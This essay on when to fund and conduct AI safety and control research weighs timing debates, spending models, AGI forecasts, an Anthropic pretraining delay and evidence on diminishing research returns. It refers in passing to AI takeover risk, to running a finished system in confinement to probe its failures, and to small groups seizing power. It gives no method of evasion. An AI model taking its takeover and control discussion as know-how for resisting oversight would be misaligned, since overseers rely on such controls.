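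Hanson replied in the comments, and he and Dai disagreed about how useful a warning would be. Dai thought the safest approaches depended on hard philosophical questions, which might take a century to answer even if people started at once. If so, a clear warning ten years ahead would come far too late. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and expected useful work to begin once people could see what the relevant systems looked like. Neither had strong evidence. But Dai's argument supports an early start mainly on the slowest and hardest questions, which are the least likely to give cheap results.

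Dai also pointed out that a donor can earn interest by waiting ten years, but a researcher cannot save up labor in the same way. If qualified people are scarce, a donor who waits will also have to compete with many other funders for them. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, from the nonprofit research group Forethought, likewise gives researchers and funders different advice. It suggests that people who know the field and can start immediately should probably concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives soon, while funders should plan for a date nearer 2035 because they need time to spend large sums well.

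Finally, Dai suggested that the warning signs might already have come. He mentioned Christiano, who considered the work urgent even though he thought a sudden takeoff fairly unlikely. Hanson was unpersuaded, because people in most research areas say their area needs more money. Dai also quoted Christiano's estimates that human labour had a 15% chance of becoming obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called the estimates crazy and said he would happily bet against them.

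Hanson later moved his analogy from the year 1000 to the year 1500, when people could have done little to control the organisations and weapons of the twentieth century. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira replied in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) that the comparison is right only in that control is complicated. Shapira expected the danger within a decade or two, whereas in 1500 the twentieth century was 400 years away. Hanson answered that Shapira had only appealed to uncertainty and had offered no way of estimating the pace of AI. Both analogies depend on the length of the gap, since a physicist in 1935 could have done far more about nuclear war than a monk in the year 1000.

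For Hanson, even a short gap would not be enough to justify starting early. In the comments on a linkpost to his 2022 essay, he wrote that people also need something useful to do now that is better than investing the money.

### How much of the work must happen in order

Hanson told Dai that solving problems depends mostly on total resources, not on time. If that were exactly true, a thousand people could do in one year what ten people do in a hundred, and a large late effort could replace an early start.

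Other readers of Dai's post doubted this. One compared alignment to general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times as fast. Another guessed that a software project's output is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers, so a hundred programmers would take half as long as ten and use five times as much labour. But some problems need only one breakthrough that a small team could make, as public-key encryption did. Separate teams can work on such a problem at the same time, and each new team adds its own chance of success.

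Ord was least certain about the effect of serial depth. The business examples he knew suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead. He couldn't tell whether the benefit of starting earlier than that would outweigh the risk of working on the wrong problem.

Christiano took serial depth more seriously but still thought it was a weaker argument than people hoped. In *A possible stance for AI control research*, he considered whether to work on kinds of AI that might arrive soon or much later. One argument for working on the later kinds was that theory often has to develop in order. Nobody could do much theoretical work on control without probability theory and logic, for instance, and future researchers might be held up by the lack of some other theory that people could develop today.

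An example shows why this didn't persuade him. Suppose a field has ten researchers for its first ten years and a hundred after that. If AI needs controlling after ten years, the first year's work is a tenth of the total. If AI needs controlling after forty years, the field will have done 3,100 researcher-years of work by then, and the first year's work is only 1/310 of the total.

If the work is completely serial, so that a hundred people get no further in a year than ten do, the first year provides one fortieth of the progress. Early work on the distant problem is then nearly eight times as valuable as before, but still only a quarter as valuable as early work on the near one. Later researchers will also have better tools and information. Christiano concluded that, other things being equal, even an extreme view of how serial the work is could not make the distant problem the better choice,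 and he saw no good evidence for such a view.

His argument is about what to work on first, and it doesn't show that starting late is safe. If a solution requires successive steps that take longer than the time left, people who start late will not finish, however many of them there are.

### Working on the systems at hand

Christiano proposed testing scalable control methods on existing AI systems. Researchers could then run experiments before advanced AI arrived, which would partly answer Hanson's complaint about abstract work.

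In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano gave the example of a car that learns to drive by copying a person. However good the learning becomes, the car will also copy the person's slow reactions and wait a few hundred milliseconds before responding to brake lights, so the method falls behind as other systems get better. Christiano objected to methods that would need unknown insights later, because they leave an unknown amount of research for someone else to do. He didn't require a method to work forever without changes, and he would have been happy with one that made future systems 1% harder to deploy.

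He did not expect advanced AI soon, and he doubted that it would use only the techniques popular in the mid-2010s. But people who studied more distant systems had to guess what those systems would be like, and he thought their guesses were at least as doubtful as his. He preferred to work on existing systems because researchers could run experiments on them. This work would also keep control researchers in touch with the engineers who would eventually have to use their methods.

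Critics replied that Christiano's advice would have failed in the past. In the 1970s and 1980s, many AI researchers worked on expert systems, programs that apply rules written by people. Someone who followed the advice then would have studied how to control expert systems, and the results would be of little use today.

Christiano thought this research would still have been a good idea. Nobody in the 1970s could be sure that such programs would never go far beyond human ability. He considered 10% a quite pessimistic estimate, at the time, of their chance of doing so, and even that was high enough to matter a great deal. The critics' alternative was to start on the abstract questions ten years sooner, but he thought later researchers could make up that delay with a little extra work.

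This is a good defence of the decision, but it implies that useful results cost more than they seem to. If only one such research programme in ten concerns the right kind of machine, each useful result costs ten times as much. Ord's guess about specific early research implies a similar increase.

### Could early work help at all?

In *Critique of Superintelligence* (2018), a series of posts about Bostrom's book, James Fodor goes further than Hanson and doubts that research can do much good before advanced AI exists. He writes in the fourth post that he knows of no important technology whose behaviour people accurately predicted and whose safety they ensured before it was developed. To control an advanced AI, researchers would need to know how its goals form and change and how it would act in a wide range of situations. Fodor asks what someone who knew all this would still have to learn to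 build one. If the answer is nothing, researchers can't solve the control problem before they learn how to build advanced AI.

He also doubts that funding can change the order in which discoveries arrive. Different people have often made the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that it came once the discoveries it depended on had been made. If so, extra money may produce small improvements and new applications, but the fundamental advance still has to wait for those earlier discoveries. Funders can't simply buy them either, because they have prerequisites of their own.

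One reader replied that early safety work can help without guaranteeing safety, and that people have seldom tried it. The first point seems right. Fodor's argument is strongest against the idea of solving the whole problem in advance, but early researchers could also produce a clearer definition, a useful test or a training method that fails less often. Simultaneous discovery is also weaker evidence than he suggests. It shows that a discovery rarely depends on one person, but the discovery might still have come later if nobody had funded the search.

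Since then, companies have built very capable systems without first learning how to predict or control their behaviour. This is consistent with Fodor's claim that people need to know how to build a system before they can control it. But now that people can build such systems, his argument gives little reason to expect research on controlling them to fail.

### What has changed since

Hanson's advice to wait depended heavily on his forecast. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. AI researchers tended to say forty or fifty years when asked directly, but Hanson put more trust in experienced researchers' accounts of the past twenty years of progress in their own specialities. He said he had no objection to Christiano's strategies if broad human-level AI was likely within twenty years using current techniques.

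That condition now looks much more plausible. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives 2038 as his median date for AI that could transform the world, though he allows about a 10% chance that it is more than a century away. His date is close to the 2040 he took from the expert survey in 2014, but the time left has fallen from about 26 years to 12.

Hanson was more successful in predicting how progress would happen. No small team has overtaken the rest of the world with a single insight. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord describes AI's contribution to its own improvement as a gradual process that involves thousands of researchers as well as AI systems. But gradual progress can still be fast, so knowing that progress is gradual doesn't tell us when advanced AI will arrive. Hanson probably greatly overestimated how long it would take.

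His own tests now favour doing the work. Engineers have real systems to examine and real faults to fix. As an example of how long a field takes to build, Ord cites AI governance, which grew in about ten years from an idea he had barely heard of into a field with hundreds of practitioners. If control research takes equally long, a start in 2015, 23 years before Ord's median date, was a little over twice as early as necessary, well short of the factor of ten that Hanson had called crazy.

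Ord has also changed his emphasis since 2014, when he wanted most specific research to wait. He now argues that people can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it will probably last until the events happen, and that the current neglect of AI safety is a reason to do direct work now. He still defends slow projects such as founding a field or finishing a doctorate, because there may be enough time for them to be useful.

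It is still hard to foresee which research will be useful for later systems. Ord notes that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, and the systems of 2035 could differ just as much from today's. Research on current models might then be as outdated as research on expert systems is now.

The number of research steps that must be done one after another matters more now that less time is left. If a control method needs twenty such steps of a year each, researchers who started in 2014 could finish in 2034. Researchers who start in 2026 will have completed only twelve by 2038, unless AI systems do enough of the research to shorten each step.

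## Models of when to spend

The value of an extra year of research depends on how many years are left before advanced AI arrives, which nobody knows. Since 2015, several researchers have built models using a range of possible arrival dates to work out which problems to study or how fast to spend. Their answers vary widely, mostly because they differ on a few assumptions.

### Early and late deadlines

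Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared research for an early scenario, where people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, with research for a late one, where this happens in 20 to 70 years. People preparing for the early scenario may have to guess what kind of AI it will be, while those preparing for the late one can look for a more general solution or recruit others first.

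Almost everyone in 2015 thought the late scenario much likelier, which seems a good reason to prepare for it. But people in later decades can also prepare for a late arrival, and only people working now can prepare for an early one. The late problem will therefore receive more work in total. If returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's earlier models, each extra unit of work adds less to a larger total. This gives:

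value of early-scenario work ÷ value of late-scenario work = likelihood × relevance × future resources

*Likelihood* is the chance of an early arrival divided by the chance of a late one. *Relevance* is the usefulness of today's work in the early scenario divided by its usefulness in the late one, and it favors the early scenario because people can see a near problem more clearly. *Future resources* is the total work the late problem will have received by its deadline, divided by the total for the early problem. The median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable by these estimates, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

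This calculation assumes that today's work has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite extreme, in which today's work leads to more work later. Effort on each problem grows exponentially, and anyone who raises the total so far by 1% keeps it 1% higher from then on. Under logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whatever the total, so the tenfold difference in future resources drops out. The comparison then depends on how much work it takes to raise each total by 1% today. The median estimate was that the late problem had already received three times as much work as the early one. This gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes late-scenario work about 1.5 times as valuable as early-scenario work.

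The answer reverses because the late problem leaves decades for other people to work on it. If the amount of later work is fixed, that work makes today's less necessary, but if later work grows out of today's, the extra decades multiply the effect of working now. The growth calculation also leaves out relevance. Including it gives 0.99, so the two scenarios are about equal.

The estimates varied too much to support a firm conclusion from the medians. After a discussion, eight people put likelihood between 0.17 and 1.7. The five estimates of each other factor ranged from 0.5 to 3 for relevance, from 1.4 to 30 for future resources and from 1 to 10 for past work. If later effort is fixed, early-scenario work is 0.12 times as valuable as late-scenario work using the lowest estimates and 153 times as valuable using the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded that both scenarios deserved attention and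 that people were perhaps neglecting the early one.

He also warned that the results depend heavily on logarithmic returns. If the value of an extra dollar instead falls in proportion to 1/z^0.375, the curve Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's grants, the tenfold difference in future resources contributes a factor of only 2.4, rather than 10. The ratio then drops from 3.3 to 0.78. Early-scenario work stays ahead only if the exponent is above about 0.48.

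Work on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early scores well because few other people will have time to add to it, which could be true even if every result took years. Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would avoid such work anyway. If an early arrival has a 1% chance, the research will look like a waste of time afterwards in 99 cases out of 100, and few people want to spend twenty years on that.

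### How fast to spend a fund

A funder with a large endowment also has to decide how much to spend this year and how much to invest. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this decision. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

In one model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together make up "preparedness". As preparedness grows, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The best spending schedule has the highest chance of success, averaged over all the dates when AGI might arrive, with a small discount for later dates.

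The model has about 40 inputs. Cook's estimates start the fund at $4 billion, growing by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. He said he had thought about each estimate for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". With his figures, the research part of the model comes to:

research gained in a year = (research spending that year)^0.3 − 0.03 × existing research

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research. With spending measured in millions of dollars, a funder who waits and then spends $100 million in a single year gets about 4 units of research, while one who spends $10 million a year for ten years gets about 20, before any of it goes out of date.

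These returns diminish within each year, but not over the life of the field. Cook could not tell whether past results make later research easier or harder, so in his version a unit of research costs the same however much people have already done. The model therefore doesn't include early results that are easier to get than later ones. Spending early is better in the model largely because rushing is expensive, so the model is not evidence that research is cheap when a field is young.

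The 0.03 annual loss accounts for results that people forget or that stop being relevant. At that rate, research from 2022 would retain 79% of its value in 2030 and 43% in 2050. Cook guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. His calculation spreads the loss over 38 years, but 2022 to 2050 is 28 years. Over 28 years, even his high estimate of 30% means losing about 4% a year, and his low estimate of 1% means losing about 16% a year. Research on current models may therefore go out of date faster than the main results assume.

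The table gives the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, for different median dates of AGI:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that funders actually spend no more than 3%. The recommended rate varies most in the hard cases, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with decades left can save enough to reach the steep part, but one with eight years left has no time to do so.

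A month later, Cook let nearly all the inputs vary at random instead of fixing them. The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Although this result came from few samples, it is a better guide than the 35% figure, which applies only to a funder who is confident that AGI is both close and hard to make safe.

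The model drew serious criticism. A reviewer who had treated the same question as a game among several funders thought the model's single funder might be a fair simplification, but found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of money spent after a final warning of AGI depended on whether it was counted in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after a warning. Another reader thought some assumption had to be wrong, because lowering standards enough to spend so fast would clearly be a terrible idea. The model has an endless supply of projects whose quality gradually declines, while real funders may already have paid for every project they thought worthwhile. If so, there may be nobody ready to do the next piece of research, even if it is cheap in theory.

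Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was how poorly it accounted for research that others would do anyway. If others do a lot of this research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The fund also turned out to be smaller than they believed. More than half of the wealth in their estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. In their model, halving the starting money lowers the discounted chance of success by 31%.

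Michael Dickens's model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* leads to slower spending. Once a decade, a funder chooses how much to spend on research and invests the rest, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. If the median arrival date is 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is only ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that. If it is a century away, the funder spends nothing for fifty years.

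Two of Dickens's assumptions keep these figures low. The first is that money left over after a safe AGI arrives still has value because the funder can do other good with it. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value, and the best schedule then used up the fund much faster, sometimes all at once. The second is that money turns into research instantly at any scale, so spending it in a rush is no less efficient. Cook's exponent of 0.3 makes a late rush very wasteful, which is more realistic for a field that has to train its researchers.

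A reader asked Dickens what would happen if the scarce resource were labour. He tried a case in which the field starts with 1% of the labour it is likely to need, recruiting and training increase its labour by 20% a year, and the median date for AGI is 2050. The best plan in this case was to only recruit and train until 2050. This goes further than Ord's 2014 advice, and it means the field would do no research in the half of cases where AGI arrives before then.

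### Research once the system exists

Safety research may be most productive after developers have built a dangerous system but before they release it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) includes such a period in a model of when to launch. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years. Launching too early could kill everyone, but about 170,000 people die of ordinary causes each day that the launch is delayed.

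In the simplest version with a choice of date, research reduces the risk of catastrophe by the same fraction every year. The best delay is then:

delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research lowers it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. With a starting risk of 50%, it gives these delays:

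| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

Waiting is most worthwhile when research makes moderate progress. If progress is very slow, a delay gains too little safety to justify the deaths that occur during it. If progress is very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, so waiting longer adds little safety.

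Bostrom then lets the rate of progress change over time. Before AGI is ready to deploy, researchers can study only its predecessors, and progress is moderate. Once the system exists, they can run it in confinement, look for ways it fails and use its abilities in their research. He expects a "safety windfall", with very rapid progress for a few weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. By then researchers have solved the easiest problems, so progress returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years and finally becomes very slow. In this model, research is most productive in the middle of the field's history rather than at the beginning.

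An example with invented rates shows what this means for earlier work. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year for the ten years before the system exists. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then by half over the following year. The risk is 17% after the first ten years and 6% after the next 16 months. In proportional terms, a month of research on the finished system reduces the risk nearly eight times as much, on average, as a month of earlier research.

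The early research is still valuable, since without it the final risk would be 17%. But an eleventh year of early research would lower the final risk by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 if no windfall followed.

Bostrom assumes that the windfall is the same size however much research came before it. It could be smaller if early researchers had already solved the easy problems, in which case their work would mainly save time later. It could be larger if they had built tests and monitoring tools for use in the first few months. Preparing in this way before the system exists is probably a better use of effort than working on problems that a few weeks with the real system would settle.

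Cook expected much less from the final months. For research after a last warning, he used an exponent of 0.05, so doubling the money would add only about 4% to the results. He thought only a few skilled people, perhaps inside the company, would have the access and tools to do useful work. Both men could be right if the windfall goes to the developer's own staff and outside donors cannot buy a share of it. Donors would then have to fund their part of the research earlier.

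The windfall also depends on someone being willing to pause. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a company that pauses alone will soon lose its lead. If nobody pauses, nearly all the research will have been done beforehand, and in the example an extra early year is again worth about 1.7 points.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. Sometimes it is even best to shorten the early period so that the windfall comes sooner. These policies favor speed largely because the scenarios count only people alive today. Someone who gave equal weight to future generations could accept a much longer delay for a small gain in safety.

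### What current forecasts change

Forecasts of when AI will transform the world now range from about a year to more than a century away. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives an 80% chance that this will happen between 3 and 100 years from now, and about a 20% chance that it will happen within five years. In a July interview with Wiblin, he still gave 2038 as his median but could not rule out a date within nine months.

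Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect it much sooner. They wrote this November forecast for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, which the forecasters translate into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone.

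The group had not expected this speed-up. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change, and even the group's most aggressive forecast at the time gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Forecasts that change this quickly are a weak basis for an exact spending plan, but they can show which conclusions depend on the date.

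Cotton-Barratt's comparison changes a great deal if the boundary between early and late is Ord's median of 2038. The two scenarios are then equally likely by definition, so the likelihood factor rises from 0.22 to 1. With the other 2015 medians unchanged, early-scenario work is 15 times as valuable if later effort is fixed and 3 times as valuable if work leads to more work. The AI Futures Project's figures give a likelihood factor between 0.5 and 1.9 even if "early" means before 2028.

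The figure for past work is probably out of date, though. By 2015 the late problem had received about three times as much work as the early one, but much of the research since then has been on current models. If the early problem has now received more than half of all the work, the growth calculation still favours the late scenario. Shorter forecasts therefore strengthen the case for direct research on near-term systems, but they don't determine where to encourage growth.

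Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds another consideration, the value of the future if people avoid an AI takeover. Two researchers separately estimated this value for worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both estimates were highest for 2035, exceeding those for 2027 by 29% and 54%. The researchers thought that a very early transition would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and that a late one would give authoritarian states more influence. On these estimates, work aimed at 2027 would have to reduce the risk of takeover by 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. That is a small correction to a factor of 15, and the researchers said they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day.

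In both spending models, the best spending rate rises as AGI gets closer. Ord's median forecast is twelve years away, which gives a best rate of nearly 5% a year in Dickens's model. The same forecast is close to the 2040 column in Cook and Corlouer's table, where the rates run from 8% to 18%. The AI Futures Project's dates are earlier than any in the table, and the nearest column has rates of 25% to 35%. No forecast of when AGI will arrive can settle the disagreement about how high the rate should be, because much of it is about whether money will still be useful afterward.

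Slow projects are the most sensitive to when advanced AI arrives. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, so on his forecast the chance of being too late reduces its expected value by only a fifth. On the AI Futures Project's November forecast, the chance of being too late by the end of 2027 would alone reduce it by between 35% and 65%. Ord worries that people who work on AI risk may already be betting on an early date when they should only be hedging against one. His own forecast supports that worry, but such a bet looks much more reasonable on the November forecast.

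### Buying six weeks

A developer can also create time for research by slowing down. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for moving the start from November to January. The company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

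The delay gives the next model's alignment and security teams the full six weeks, but it gives the rest of the world far less, since competitors carry on and Anthropic's researchers still have their existing models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) called Amodei's essay announcing the delay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough.

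Forecasters have also estimated how much time other measures would gain. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would delay it by 37 days. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would gain about a year.

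Anthropic's delay also comes before the most productive period in Bostrom's model, because nobody can study the next AI system until it exists. At the invented rates used earlier, six weeks of research on earlier systems would remove about 1% of the risk, while six weeks with a finished AGI would remove about 13%. This suggests training on schedule and holding back the finished system instead. But security has to be ready before there are weights to steal, and some alignment changes may have to be made during pretraining.

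Opinions differ on how much time would be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should slow capabilities growth so that work on preventing risks can keep up, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. Six weeks is much shorter than either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That may matter more than the delay, because those researchers can keep working on safety after training resumes in January.

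## What other fields show about early progress

People who model spending on AI safety have had to guess how quickly research produces results, because control research has no long record to measure. Physics, medicine and engineering do have long records, and these partly support the idea that young fields progress more cheaply.

### Counting discoveries and drugs

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher tried to measure this in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress* by counting "first-rate" discoveries. According to Cotton-Barratt, Rescher observed that these discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources spent on science grew exponentially. Suppose a field's budget doubles every 15 years and the field makes ten first-rate discoveries in each 15-year period. Each ten discoveries then cost twice as much as the previous ten, so the number of discoveries rises with the logarithm of total spending.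 Cotton-Barratt's theoretical models predict the same pattern.

In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, Rescher attributes the rising cost of research to instruments. He compares research to exploring a space of temperatures, pressures and field strengths. Conditions close to everyday life are easy to reach, but more extreme ones require more powerful and expensive equipment.

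This can't be the whole explanation, because returns seem to diminish in mathematics too. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the idea on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics and found no difference between them. He derived his square-root law for young fields and logarithmic law for mature ones by comparing the number of people working in each field with the number of first-rate contributors. Under a square-root law, a field needs four times as many people to get twice as many first-rate ones. If 10 of the first 100 contributors are first-rate, then 100 of the first 10,000 will be.

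Both curves are a reason to start early, since the share of first-rate people is highest when the field is small. But Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of such people is a good measure of a field's progress, and founders may owe part of their reputation to having arrived first. Wagner-Döbler also found that the relation between effort and results fluctuated a lot, so a few good years in a young field may just be the top of a cycle. Outstanding results in nineteenth-century mathematics came to require more effort, but he found that returns on effort were constant or even increasing for ordinary results such as new formulas, theorems and axioms.

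Drug research has a more objective measure, the number of new drugs that regulators approve. Cotton-Barratt notes that this number has grown roughly in a straight line in the United States, despite exponentially growing resources. Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, estimates that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of industry research fell roughly a hundredfold in the decades up to 2010, after adjusting for inflation. The trend is known as Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, because computer chips improved enormously over the same period. The tools of drug research also improved enormously, and DNA sequencing improved even faster than chips, but the cost per new drug kept rising.

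Some of this increase has little to do with a shortage of easy discoveries. Regulators ask for more evidence than they did in the 1950s, and a new drug has to compete with all the old ones. An approval also counts the same whether the drug cures a disease or slightly improves on an existing treatment.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured growth instead of counting discoveries. They define:

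research productivity = yearly growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides research spending by the average income of men with a college degree to get the effective number of researchers. A laboratory that buys an expensive machine therefore counts as having hired more people, and a less able researcher on a low salary counts as less than one person.

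The best example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. From 1971, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or steady growth of 35% a year. By 2014, the industry needed 18 times as many effective researchers to maintain that rate, so research productivity had fallen by 6.8% a year. The size of the fall depends on whose spending one includes, but even the most conservative estimate for the industry is eightfold.

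Farming shows a similar trend. Yields of the main US crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on improving them grew between 6 and 24 times, depending on the crop. These figures come from a summary of the crop data in Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which disputes the paper's conclusion. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for seeds and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that extends the finding beyond the United States.

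All these figures treat an idea as a percentage improvement. Bloom and colleagues say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, a chip in 2014 held about three million times as many as one in 1971. Measured instead by transistors added per researcher, productivity rose more than 160,000-fold.

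Cotton-Barratt suspects that progress in chips and drugs follows the same law, despite the two fields' opposite reputations. Advances in chipmaking multiply each other's effects, while each new drug adds one to the total. A steady supply of advances therefore produces exponential growth in chipmaking but linear growth in the number of drugs. Progress in control research is probably better measured in percentages than in absolute amounts, since a method that fails once in a thousand tasks has to become ten times as reliable to fail once in ten thousand.

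The chip data start 24 years after the invention of the transistor, when companies already knew how to make chips. They show how the cost of improving a working technology rises, so they are good evidence for early work on a control method that already works to some extent. They don't measure the cost of finding a first method that works.

Bloom and colleagues also suggest that research productivity in chips fell so fast because research effort grew so fast. Progress uses up the easy ideas, so a field that expands quickly runs out of them in fewer years. A donor to a fast-growing field may therefore have little time before further progress becomes more expensive.

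### Replies to Bloom

Researchers can also leave a field when progress there becomes harder. The economics blog Noahpinion mentions the objection that the set of scientific fields is not fixed, so progress need not get harder overall even if it gets harder in each field. Bloom and colleagues had anticipated this and checked the whole US economy. Research effort had grown by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. New fields may well be more productive than old ones, but there have been too few of them, or their advantage has been too small, to keep average productivity from falling.

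Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute the link between growth and ideas in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending rose on average. Firms' growth, adjusted for the growth in their patents, fell.

According to Asterisk's discussion of an earlier version of the study, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977, although the data are too variable to be sure that it rose at all. The number of "breakthrough" patents per dollar has tripled. These patents are worded differently from earlier ones but similarly to later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on them. Asterisk concludes that the fault lies in markets, where less productive firms have gained ground on more productive ones.

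Patents measure ideas imperfectly, because a company can split one invention into several patents. The breakthrough count reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The usual argument for early control research is that young fields are cheap because old ones have run short of ideas. If Fort and colleagues are even roughly right, old fields have not run short of ideas, which weakens that argument.

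*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them, and that over the long run this improvement has generally outweighed the added difficulty. This is more encouraging for science as a whole than for anyone who wants to start early, because later researchers will have better methods.

### Small fields and large ones

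Small fields may have another advantage because researchers can read most of their colleagues' work. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that when too many papers appear at once, overloaded readers rely on famous ones, and authors tie their own work to those papers to get it published. New ideas also compete for attention, so few spread through the whole field.

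The citations fit this account. In a field with 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changes a lot from one year to the next, with a correlation of only 0.25. With 100,000 papers a year, the correlation is 0.74. Chu and Evans also used a measure of disruption, which is high when later papers cite a new paper without citing the older work it was based on. The last column of the table multiplies their estimates by the number of papers:

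| Papers in the field that year | Share that disrupt earlier work | Share in the most disruptive 5% | Number in the most disruptive 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

Larger fields still produce more highly disruptive papers, but the number of extra papers needed to get one more rises from about 33 between the first two rows to 375 between the last two. Each tenfold increase in papers adds roughly the same number of highly disruptive ones. This is close to Rescher's logarithm, although the input here is one year's papers rather than everything the field has ever spent.

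Large fields also tend to be old, so age might explain the pattern instead. Chu and Evans tried to separate the effects of size and age in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. Publishing ten times as many papers stabilized the ranking about as much as 15 years of ageing did. They could not directly rule out that small fields explore until they find a productive set of ideas and then grow because of it, in which case the stable ranking would be a sign of success.

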